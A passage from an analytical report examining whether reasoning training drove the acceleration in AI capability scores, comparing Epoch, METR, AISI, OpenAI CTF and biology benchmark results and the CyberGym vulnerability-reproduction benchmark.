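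Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. This fits poorly with the idea that reasoning training helps wherever a program can check the answer, since a program can check these answers too. Epoch suggests the format may be responsible. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. CTFs are more like METR's tasks, because in both the model can run commands and react to the results. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

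The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, so they provide little evidence about laboratory work. Epoch also warns that the term "reasoning model" covers several changes. Within a few months, companies increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had their models write out long chains of thought.

### Fourteen points a year against six

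Epoch AI updated the comparison for the capabilities index with data from 1 September 2026. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for ordinary models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The record also jumped from 130.0 to 136.6 on 12 September 2024 with o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview. At 6 points a year, ordinary models would have taken about 13 months to gain as much.

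The difference in slope is weaker evidence than the sudden gain, because a straight line describes the ordinary models badly:

| Ordinary model | Release | Index score | Distance from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated | September 2024 | 132.7 | −0.1 |
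| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 134.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | +2.1 |

Ordinary models barely improved in the year after GPT-4, then gained 11 points in the following year. The faster progress began before o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than four months after Claude 3 Opus, scored 3.5 points higher. When the comparison starts at Claude 3 Opus, ordinary models gained about 11 points a year and reasoning models 14, so most of the difference in slope disappears.

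This reading has weaknesses too. GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and if its true value is near the bottom, there was no flat year. Some of the gains in ordinary models released after September 2024 may also come from distillation from reasoning models, as they did in DeepSeek-V3.

To simplify the classification, Epoch counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the ordinary line ends in February 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, four months before a separate "Thinking" version. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, while the ordinary line, extended to July, would have reached only about 137.9.

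### Signs that progress sped up earlier

In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the date of the change directly. It fitted two lines that met at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put it on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview's release. The index rose by about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before o1-preview's release. For METR's time horizons, however, Epoch put the break in October 2024, the month after the release.

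An independent analysis of METR's time horizons put the acceleration earlier, with a median estimate of late April 2024. The analyst fitted a trend line with one change in slope thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models each time. Half of the estimates fell between February and early May. In this fit, several non-reasoning models were already on the steeper part of the line. But when the analyst fitted separate lines to models with and without long chains of thought, the result looked like good evidence that reasoning had an effect. The analyst added that companies might have increased reinforcement learning at the same time.

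The two analyses of time horizons therefore give dates about six months apart, and o1-preview was released between them. There are good reasons to treat both dates as approximate.

Requiring the lines to meet can place the break before the real change. If Epoch's September figures are exactly right, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the ordinary line when OpenAI released o1-preview, and it was rising 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the lines meet 4.7 / 8 = 0.59 years earlier, in February 2024. If the real change was a sudden gain in September, a line that can bend but can't jump has to steepen too early, probably somewhere between February and September. April is within that range.

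A gradual speed-up also produces a misleading break. If scores follow a parabola and the data points are evenly spaced, the best-fitting broken line bends exactly halfway through the period. The data for Epoch's capabilities index ran from December 2021 to December 2025, so the halfway point is December 2023, only four months before the estimated break. Epoch did not compare its broken line with a smooth exponential curve in that analysis, but it did in the later study of four measures.

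Epoch also had only 17 record-setting scores over four years, so one or two unusual models can move the break by months.

### What happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most important of these models. Epoch AI reproduces METR's time horizons from an earlier version of its tasks:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
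| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 29.6 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 minutes |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled the record of 8.6 minutes three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, which raised it by only another 19%, to 22.2 minutes. Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole increase would have come on the day of o1-preview's release, and the timing would have seemed to favour reasoning models strongly. The uncertainty intervals (9 to 34 minutes for Claude and 12 to 41 for o1-preview) overlap too much to tell from METR's figures which model was better.

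The extra computation used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems too small to explain its lead over GPT-4. Epoch's rough estimates are 2.7 × 10^25 operations for Claude and 2.1 × 10^25 for the original GPT-4. Claude's training therefore used about 30% more computation, but its time horizon was 3.5 times as long. Epoch also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the model was mid-sized and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. If so, the gain did not come from distilling a bigger model, and the most likely explanations are better data, better training methods and reinforcement learning.

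The reasoning-training explanation could still hold if Anthropic used reinforcement learning without long chains of thought. A company can reward code that passes its tests without encouraging the model to reason at length first, which would fit the model's large gains in software repair. The upgraded version also outperformed o1-preview on METR's tasks, while the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o reached only 9.2 minutes, so not every leading developer had already adopted whatever improved Claude. But this evidence is indirect, and better training data for programming could produce the same pattern.

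The reply also replaces the original claim with a broader one. If reinforcement learning produced Claude's gain, it could still be the main cause of the wider rise, but long reasoning would not be necessary, and September 2024 would no longer be the date to test. Supporters could attribute any earlier gain to unannounced reinforcement learning, which makes the broader claim much harder to refute by timing. The narrower claim, that training models to reason at length started the acceleration, is easier to test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is evidence against it.

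### Biology and cyber scores

The clearest early progress on hazardous tasks was in biology. Models first outscored experts on biology questions and text-based troubleshooting before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so reasoning models can't explain either result.

Reasoning models may still have helped with later gains. The best score in AISI's biology results rose by about 15 percentage points between 2022 and early 2024, and by about 23 points between then and late 2025. The two periods were roughly equal in length, so progress was already substantial in the first and somewhat faster in the second. In troubleshooting, the best score nearly doubled between mid-2024 and late 2025, and reasoning models were available for most of that time. Based on timing, reasoning training could therefore have contributed a lot to the models' lead over the experts, but not to the first time a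 model overtook them.

For cyber tasks, the main evidence is AISI's series of doubling-time estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of at most eight months, using data going back to early 2023. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, using only data since late 2024. The later estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, while the earlier one applied to both 50% and 80% success.

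The drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 looks like an acceleration when reasoning models arrived. If both figures were exact, the rate of progress would even have tripled. The 32 months to October 2025 would contain four doublings, about 2.6 of them in the last 12 months. That leaves about 1.4 for the first 20 months, or one every 14 months, compared with one every 4.7 months after that.

But the two estimates differ in method as well as period. For the first, AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long each task would take a human. By the time it published the second, it had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks. AISI also had few models to work with, although the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out.

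The later estimate also lacks a baseline from before reasoning models. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, from the technology news site The Decoder, describes the institute's chart. Its time axis starts in early 2025, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are among the older models. A chart of reasoning models can show how fast they improved, but not whether ordinary models had been improving more slowly.

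The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate that goes back further. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on offensive security tasks with the help of ten professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. This supports an acceleration in cyber skills, but the faster period includes models from the months before o1-preview, so the estimate can't show whether the acceleration began before or after o1-preview's release.

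#### A further jump in 2026

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored above both of AISI's trends, and AISI does not know whether their scores are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. Reasoning models had existed for a year and a half by then, so their arrival can't explain the higher scores, though more reasoning training could.

A model's release date is only a rough guide to when its abilities improved. According to The Decoder, an early version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete the other cyber range AISI used, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts.

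The estimated pace also depends on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026 and containing the latest estimate in the series, reports that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget would correspond to about 2.9 months with the larger one.

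The token budget affects measured progress because long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A fixed low limit can therefore hide part of an acceleration, while raising the limit between model generations can make progress look faster than it was. AISI kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens for its 4.7-month estimate to make the models comparable, so a growing budget did not produce that figure.

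### How much a date can settle

Timing is most useful for ruling out causes. A training method that a developer adopted later can't explain the scores of a model it released in June 2024. Timing can also help set a limit on estimates of how much reasoning models contributed, but that limit depends on what would have happened without them.

Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, the best score on the capabilities index rose from 126.2 to 155.1, a gain of 28.9 points. Only 3.8 points came before o1-preview, so reasoning models could account for at most the other 25.1, or 87% of the gain. That maximum assumes that ordinary models would have stopped improving in September 2024, which is implausible. If they had continued along the line that Epoch AI fitted, they would have reached about 140.6 by December 2025, leaving 14.5 points, or 50% of the gain, for reasoning models. If they had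 instead kept improving by 11 points a year, as they did from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, they would have reached 146.4, leaving 8.7 points, or 30%.

Whether reasoning models contributed most of the gain on this index therefore depends on which earlier trend one extends. Distillation could make both lower shares too small, since it would have raised the scores of the later ordinary models. The calculation also doesn't directly cover hazardous tasks, and the published scores for those tasks don't allow the same comparison.

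A precise break date would still not identify the cause. Suppose a score depends on reinforcement learning R and inference compute I:

score = a + bR + cI

If companies increase reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same month and the score rises by 10 points, the two effects add up to 10 points. Reinforcement learning might have added 9 points and inference compute 1, or the other way round. More scores from later models don't help if both keep rising together. To separate the two effects, researchers need models that differ in one but not the other.

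## Models of the same generation with and without reasoning training

Comparing two models from the same months can separate causes that release dates can't, if only one had reasoning training and both took the same tests. OpenAI has published the most useful scores for this, because it gave capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) and laboratory questions to most of its major models from GPT-4o onwards. In one week of February 2025, it also published system cards for two models it had improved in different ways. GPT-4.5 was its largest model and did not write out a long chain of thought. Deep research ran on an early version of o3.

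### OpenAI's CTF scores

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten or twelve tries. Every model worked on a Linux system with common security tools. The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and the other rows come from the system cards for later models. OpenAI published two sets of scores for o1-preview, and the table uses the later set.

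| Model and date of card | Reasoning training | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Tries per task | Rounds of tool use | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | No | 19% | 0% | 1% | 10 | 30 | 172, of four kinds |
| o1-preview (December 2024) | Yes | 50% | 25% | 16% | 12 | 60 | Over 100, of five kinds |
| o1 (December 2024) | Yes | 46% | 13% | 13% | 12 | 60 | Same as o1-preview |
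| o3-mini (31 January 2025) | Yes | 61% | 21% | 21% | 12 | 60 | Under 10% repaired since o1 |
| Deep research, browsing off (25 February 2025) | Yes | 82% | 55% | 47% | 12, from 16 runs | Not stated | Includes the repairs |
| GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) | No | 53% | 16% | 2% | 12, from 16 runs | Not stated | Includes the repairs |

GPT-4o's scores are a poor baseline for the other models because it had fewer tries, half as many rounds of tool use and a different set of tasks. The difference in tries probably matters least, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each try has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries and 46% in twelve. The limit on tool use could matter far more, because a model limited to 30 rounds can't complete a solution that takes 40, however many times it tries.

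In December 2024, OpenAI gave the same test to o1-preview and a near-final version of o1. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an informal post by Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, saying that the released o1 should be better than the version scored on a machine-learning benchmark.

OpenAI (2025) repaired some faulty tasks for the o3-mini system card, fewer than a tenth of the total. But o3-mini leads o1 by only eight points on collegiate and professional tasks, so the repairs could account for the entire lead.

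The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, GPT-4.5 and deep research. OpenAI describes the tasks, tools and scoring in nearly the same words on both cards. It ran each task 16 times and took the 12-try score "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one run). If that means the most favourable 12 of the 16, each model effectively had 16 tries, and a task with a 5% success rate per try would count as solved 56% of the time instead of 46%. This would help both models equally but give them a small advantage over the earlier models.

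OpenAI wrote that deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on collegiate tasks, but deep research's 55% is more than four times the 13% reported in o1's system card. OpenAI may have been using a revised o1 score of about 19%.

### GPT-4.5 against deep research

On professional tasks, deep research scored 47% and GPT-4.5 scored 2%. The cards don't give the number of professional tasks, but if there were about 50, GPT-4.5 solved one and deep research solved 23 or 24, a difference too large to be due to chance.

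Deep research's advantage over GPT-4.5 holds even on a single try. GPT-4.5 scored 2% with 12 tries, so its average success rate on a single try was at most 2%. Deep research solved about 18% of professional tasks on a single try, at least nine times GPT-4.5's rate, after OpenAI removed the runs that found answers online. Its score with browsing off was close to that. GPT-4.5 might have solved many more tasks with hundreds of tries, as the base models did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, but OpenAI's 12-try test can't show whether it would.

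On easier tasks, however, GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1, leading by seven points on high-school tasks and three on collegiate ones, though the repairs and extra runs may have produced those leads. On professional tasks, o1 led by 11 points. Larger pretraining seems to have helped about as much as OpenAI's early reasoning training on the easier tasks, and much less on the hardest.

The results for o3-mini are the strongest evidence that knowledge from pretraining was not what the hard CTFs required. OpenAI introduced it as a faster model that was especially good at coding. On a test of facts about people, OpenAI reported that o3-mini answered 22% correctly, and OpenAI (2025) reported 78% for GPT-4.5. Yet o3-mini solved 21% of the professional CTFs. The model that knew far less about people was about ten times as successful at hard security exercises. (Facts about people are only a rough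 measure of knowledge, and o3-mini may have known more about software.)

OpenAI's descriptions of the runs also suggest what reasoning training changed. OpenAI found that GPT-4o often chose a reasonable first strategy and could correct mistakes in its code, but often failed to switch when the strategy didn't work. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-preview and o1-mini were better at dividing a task into parts and revising a failed plan. Most of their solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one case, a model used a simple programming technique to solve a challenge designed around an advanced one. OpenAI also said that planning and backtracking had long been bottlenecks in applying AI to offensive security.

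#### How much of the gap came from having reasoning training at all

OpenAI's cybersecurity risk ratings are too coarse to identify a cause, since they put models that solved 2% and 21% of the professional tasks in the same category. OpenAI rated deep research medium risk and GPT-4.5 low risk, a difference that seems to fit an effect of reasoning training. But it also rated o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini low, and all three had reasoning training.

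On professional tasks, deep research, which was built on an early o3, scored 45 points higher than GPT-4.5. The reasoning training used in o1 would account for 11 of those points, and the reasoning training used in o3-mini would account for 19. The other 26 points are the gap between o3-mini and deep research, which are both reasoning models. OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute in reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and had trained deep research to use tools. Most of the 45-point gap therefore came from more reinforcement learning, tool training or a better base model, rather than from the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI had finished by January 2025.

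This is compatible with reasoning training having caused most of the rise, if the effect grew with the amount of training. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that models either reason or don't, and that gaining the ability to reason explains the jump.

Deep research also outscored GPT-4.5 on other long computer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, deep research scored 68% and GPT-4.5 scored 38%. On a set of basic computer tasks such as setting up a server, OpenAI reported scores of 78% for deep research and 40% for GPT-4.5. But both models scored 11% on a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, as did o1 and o3-mini. The advantage of reasoning models on CTFs therefore extends to some other tasks in which a model works alone on a computer, but not to all of them.

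GPT-4.5 did much better on METR's tests. METR estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes for an earlier version of the model, compared with about nine minutes for GPT-4o, 22 for o1-preview and 39 for o1. By this measure, GPT-4.5 made most of the progress from GPT-4o to o1 without reasoning training, so the size of the advantage from reasoning training depends heavily on the test. METR's tasks are mostly in programming and machine learning, and failing to change plans may hurt performance more in professional CTFs.

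### Laboratory questions

OpenAI rated both models a medium risk in the chemical and biological category because it judged that each could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It had rated GPT-4o a low risk. GPT-4.5 received the same rating as the reasoning models, although it had no reasoning training.

The scores on individual tests are more informative. All of these are for released versions, and deep research could browse:

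| Test | Format | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Open-ended | 16% | 24% | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| BioLP-Bench | Short answer | About 20% | 33–34% | About 38% | 29% | Over 38% |
| SecureBio's virology questions | Multiple choice | 41% | 59% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Not stated | Over 63% | Under 63% | 72% | 68% or 72% |
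| WMDP, biology part | Multiple choice | Not stated | 86% | 86% | 85% | 90% |

(OpenAI published some of these scores only as differences between models. GPT-4o's scores and o1's score on ProtocolQA follow from those differences.)

Deep research's largest clear lead over GPT-4.5 on the biology tests was ten points, on ProtocolQA, compared with 29 to 45 points on the CTFs. GPT-4.5, which had neither reasoning training nor a browser, scored one point higher than deep research on the virology questions and at least as high on the tacit knowledge test.

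The gap on WMDP could be small because every model scored at least 85%, which left little room for a difference. That can't explain the small gap on ProtocolQA, where every model scored well below the median expert.

Another way to compare pretraining with reasoning training is to ask how much of o1's improvement over GPT-4o the larger model also achieved:

| Test | o1's gain over GPT-4o | GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o | Share |
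|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 18 points | 15 points | 83% |
| BioLP-Bench | About 13 points | About 9 points | About 70% |
| ProtocolQA | 8 points | 2 points | 25% |

Larger pretraining helped nearly as much as reasoning training on the virology questions, but it did little for ProtocolQA. Both tests cover troubleshooting in biology, so the difference in results can't be explained simply by a divide between cyber and biology.

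The question format may be part of the explanation. A model that has read enough can recognise the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but ProtocolQA gives no options, so the model has to work out which step went wrong and propose a fix. If the format matters in this way, reasoning training helps wherever a model has to find the answer itself, and the laboratory tests seem to depend less on that training partly because so many of them are multiple choice.

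The ProtocolQA result is not strong evidence on its own. The ten-point gap is about 11 of 108 questions, and two equally good models would differ by that much about 8% of the time. BioLP-Bench shows a similar gap on 800 questions, but those questions come from only 11 protocols, about 70 each, so chance familiarity with one protocol could raise a model's score on dozens of questions.

#### Written answers and questions from experience

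Two other comparisons favour reasoning training in biology. In September 2024, OpenAI had 44 biologists compare models' long answers to questions about biological threats with experts' answers. In 5,575 comparisons, the biologists judged GPT-4o's answer more accurate than the expert's 51.5% of the time. The figure was 67.4% for o1-mini and 72.4% for o1-preview. OpenAI used versions without the final safety training because the released models refused some of the questions.

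The biologists rated o1-mini's answers as much easier to carry out than the experts' but less understandable than GPT-4o's. They judged the answers by reading them, and nobody tested the answers in a laboratory, so a more confident or more complete style could have raised the scores.

The other comparison used 50 open-ended questions about problems that virologists and molecular biologists had met in their careers. OpenAI chose problems whose solutions are not widely known. The o1 models scored at least 11 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3-mini did about as well as the o1 models. If such knowledge came only from experience or text, o3-mini should have done worse, because it is a small model that knows fewer facts. It may be possible to work out some of the answers from general principles of laboratory work.

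The scores support a limited version of the idea that cyber performance depends on reasoning training, while biology performance also depends on knowledge. With pretraining alone, GPT-4.5 matched the reasoning models on multiple-choice biology but scored far below them on professional CTFs. The reasoning models had a moderate lead on open-ended troubleshooting.

### What else differed between the models

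GPT-4.5 and deep research differ in more than reasoning training. OpenAI has not said which base model o3 used, but it called GPT-4.5 its largest model, so a bigger base is an unlikely explanation for deep research's lead. A base trained on more or better code could still have helped. Memorised solutions are also an unlikely explanation. The CTFs were public, and larger pretraining gives a model more chances to memorise published solutions, yet GPT-4.5 solved only 2% of the professional tasks.

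GPT-4.5 may not be strictly a model without reasoning training, because OpenAI trained it partly on data from smaller models. If any of those were reasoning models, GPT-4.5 could have learned some of their behavior, and the gap between it and reasoning models would understate the effect of reasoning training.

Tool training is a more serious problem for the comparison, because deep research kept the benefit of it even with its browser off. The o3-mini result helps a little, because OpenAI's account of that model's training describes reinforcement learning on chains of thought and does not mention tools. o3-mini still scored 19 points higher than GPT-4.5 on professional tasks. If it had no tool training, that difference is a better estimate of the effect of reasoning training alone than the 45-point difference between GPT-4.5 and deep research.

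Developers can also train models on the exercises themselves. When it released its gpt-oss models, OpenAI reported that it had trained a cyber version on collegiate CTFs, and it left that version's collegiate scores out of the results. If o3's training included similar exercises, some of deep research's lead would come from practice at CTFs and would not carry over to other reasoning models.

Refusals distort some comparisons more than others. The released GPT-4.5 scored 0% on every stage of a test about planning a biological threat, because it refused to answer. The version without safety training scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage. Refusals probably had little effect on the CTFs, since the released model solved 53% of the high-school tasks.

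OpenAI can avoid refusals by testing the version without safety training, but that version may have different abilities. GPT-4.5 scored 25% on OpenAI's basic computer tasks before safety training and 40% after, and o3-mini rose from 18% to 23% on ProtocolQA. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, the released reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 54% and a version trained only to be helpful scored 43%, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. The difference between two versions of one model can therefore be larger than the difference between GPT-4.5 and deep research on ProtocolQA.

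Unequal elicitation could also have lowered GPT-4.5's scores. METR tested it in a scaffold optimised for o1, and OpenAI used software written for o1 on its basic computer tasks. If the CTF software also suited reasoning models best, part of the gap comes from the scaffold. OpenAI adjusted deep research's settings and tools to get the best results, but only for the version without safety training. The 47% score belongs to the released version, which was tested without these adjustments.

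Comparing two models built on the same base would remove some of these doubts. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base, but the closest evidence about exploitation is R1's small lead in software engineering, and V3 had already learned from an earlier version of R1.

### From 27% to 76% between two reasoning models

The largest rise on OpenAI's CTFs came after all of its leading models had reasoning training. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, scored 76% in November. The 49-point rise between these two reasoning models is slightly larger than the difference between GPT-4.5 and deep research.

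GPT-5's 27% can't be compared directly with the 47% that deep research scored in February, because OpenAI replaced many of the CTFs with newer ones in July 2025 and removed the trivial ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 on the new set, with o3 slightly ahead on professional tasks. So reasoning models made little progress on this test between April and August, and then a great deal in the next three months.

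#### OpenAI's explanation

According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's Fouad Matin named the model's ability to work for a long time as the main driver. He added that defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks that depend on this ability.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that cyber tasks can fill this window quickly, because the model tries many approaches and the commands it runs can produce long logs. OpenAI had seen GPT-4o fill its window by printing large files. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the first model OpenAI trained to continue from one window to the next, through a process called compaction. OpenAI allowed it up to ten windows in the tests.

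If 60% of the tasks in a test need more text than one context window holds, a model confined to one window can score at most 40%, whether it gets 12 tries or 1,000. Removing that limit can raise the score sharply even if the model is no better at any single step.

The same explanation would apply to the model's gains on CVE-Bench, which tests how well models attack flaws in real web applications. OpenAI counted only the first try on this test, and credited the improvement there to the use of several windows too.

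#### Evidence from other tests

OpenAI had Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, test the model as well. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and didn't make full use of it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did no better than GPT-5:

| Level of challenge | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

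One would expect this if most of the rise on OpenAI's CTFs came from compaction. But Irregular used different challenges, which may not have been long enough to fill a context window.

This explanation is complicated by the result from METR, which had software for compaction but, in the time available, found no significant improvement over its usual scaffold. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, only 20% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 15 minutes. Compaction may help much more on tasks that produce a lot of text, such as CTFs, than on METR's tasks.

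Results from OpenAI's cyber ranges suggest that other changes mattered too. OpenAI reported results for four models on four of its scenarios, counting a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5 passed none, GPT-5.1 passed one, GPT-5-Codex passed two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 for programming, released before OpenAI had trained any model for compaction. Its two passes are some evidence that training on long software tasks improves performance at network attacks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had an updated underlying model and was trained on tasks in software engineering, research and computer use, so OpenAI changed several things at once.

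Model size was not the obstacle on the ranges. In August, OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version and a smaller "mini" version on five scenarios without hints. The larger model solved none. The smaller one solved one scenario, in two of 30 tries. With hints, it was also the first model to solve the scenario that combined a long chain of actions with deep expertise. OpenAI thinks the likely reason is that the smaller model typically worked for longer. (The comparison included o3 and ChatGPT agent but not GPT-5's fast version, so it can't show what reasoning training added.)

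The 27% may also have understated what GPT-5 could do. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) reports the model's results in live competitions, where no published solutions existed. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in the qualifying round of one of the year's most highly rated contests, after being in the top three for a third of the round. It beat about 90% of the teams in two other contests. The experimenters pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's Codex, and when an answer from ChatGPT failed, they sometimes showed it the error message. That is more help than OpenAI's test provides, and a rank among human teams doesn't convert into a percentage. Still, a model that did this well could probably have scored above 27% on OpenAI's tasks under better conditions. If so, some of the 49-point rise came from giving the newer model better conditions.

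The biology results changed much less. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, five points more than GPT-4.5 scored nine months earlier, and it remained below the median expert on ProtocolQA. A written question about a failed experiment fits easily into one context window, so compaction could not help.

How much this counts against reasoning training depends on what the term covers. If it means only reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, GPT-5 already had it, and something else produced the rise from 27% to 76%. If it also covers reinforcement learning that teaches a model to keep working over millions of tokens, the same method also produced the rise. Even under the narrower definition, compaction may help only a model that can already plan and correct itself. To test this, OpenAI would have to teach compaction to a model that doesn't use long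 chains of thought and give it the same ten context windows.

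## The same model with more or less thinking

Testing one model with its thinking mode on and off gives a cleaner comparison than testing two different models, because differences in pretraining, size or tool training can't explain a gap between its two scores.

### What a thinking switch isolates

As in Epoch AI's estimate, the gain from reasoning training has two parts:

training effect = trained model's score with thinking off − untrained model's score

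thinking effect = trained model's score with thinking on − its score with thinking off

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off measures only the effect of thinking. Even if that effect is large, long thinking might not help a model without reasoning training as much, since the tested model was trained to use it.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off can also overstate the benefit of thinking. A model trained to use long chains of thought may do worse than an ordinary model when it has to answer at once. Part of the measured gain from thinking then comes from making up for a weakness that the training created.

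The same caution applies to GPT-5 at minimal effort, which is still a model with reasoning training.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on real software flaws. The benchmark contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. Google's automated testing service had found the flaws, and the projects have since fixed them.

For each task, the model receives a short description of the flaw and the source code from before the fix, typically more than 1,000 files. It must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs the input on the old and repaired versions, and the attempt succeeds if only the old one crashes. This is reproduction rather than full exploitation, because a crash shows that the flaw exists but doesn't give an attacker control of the system. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public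 report.

In the main run, Wang and colleagues put eleven models into a scaffold called OpenHands and allowed each up to 100 iterations per task. They turned thinking off to save money, except for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that doesn't allow it. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Thinking | Tasks reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 11.9% |
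| GPT-4.1 | No thinking mode | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal effort | 7.8% |
| o4-mini | Medium effort | 2.5% |

(The last four figures combine counts that Wang and colleagues published separately for flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff.)

The only model in the table with more than minimal thinking, o4-mini, came last. Wang and colleagues looked at its runs and found that it often asked the user to confirm a step and then stopped. No user was there to answer, so its low score is partly due to this behavior and is weak evidence about what reasoning can do.

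Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced about 90 more flaws than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models had thinking turned off, so this gain did not depend on longer thinking during the test.

Wang and colleagues compared thinking modes in four models on a random subset of 300 tasks. They kept the limit of 100 iterations in both modes but allowed more output tokens when thinking was on. GPT-5 rose from 7.7% (23 tasks) at minimal effort to 22.0% (66 tasks) at high effort, overtaking Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, gained only modestly.

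GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored 9.4% on these tasks, slightly more than GPT-5 at minimal effort. If its score is a rough estimate of what GPT-5 would have scored without reasoning training, that training lowered the score by about 2 points and thinking during the test raised it by about 14. The whole gain would then have come from thinking, whereas Epoch AI's split between training and thinking on general benchmarks was roughly even. But GPT-4.1 is not GPT-5's base model, and minimal effort may put GPT-5 at a disadvantage that a model without reasoning training doesn't have.

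Memory of published flaws probably didn't affect the comparison much. At minimal effort, GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of the flaws disclosed before its knowledge cutoff and 8.0% of those disclosed after it. Wang and colleagues did not report the same check for high effort.

They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 current projects for unknown flaws. GPT-5 at high effort found 22 that the team could confirm, and GPT-4.1 found 7. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to thinking alone, but GPT-5's advantage also held for flaws that no one had described.

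### Why the gains differ so much

The models in the CyberGym comparison got different amounts of extra thinking. Both Claude models had a thinking budget of only 2,048 tokens, while GPT-5 ran at high effort. A larger budget might have helped the Claude models more.

Wang and colleagues also disabled tool use for the Claude models in this comparison, because those models thought only after a user message, not after a tool's output. They presumably disabled only the built-in format for calling tools, since an agent with no tools could not have tested its inputs. The Claude models may therefore have worked in a less familiar format in both modes.

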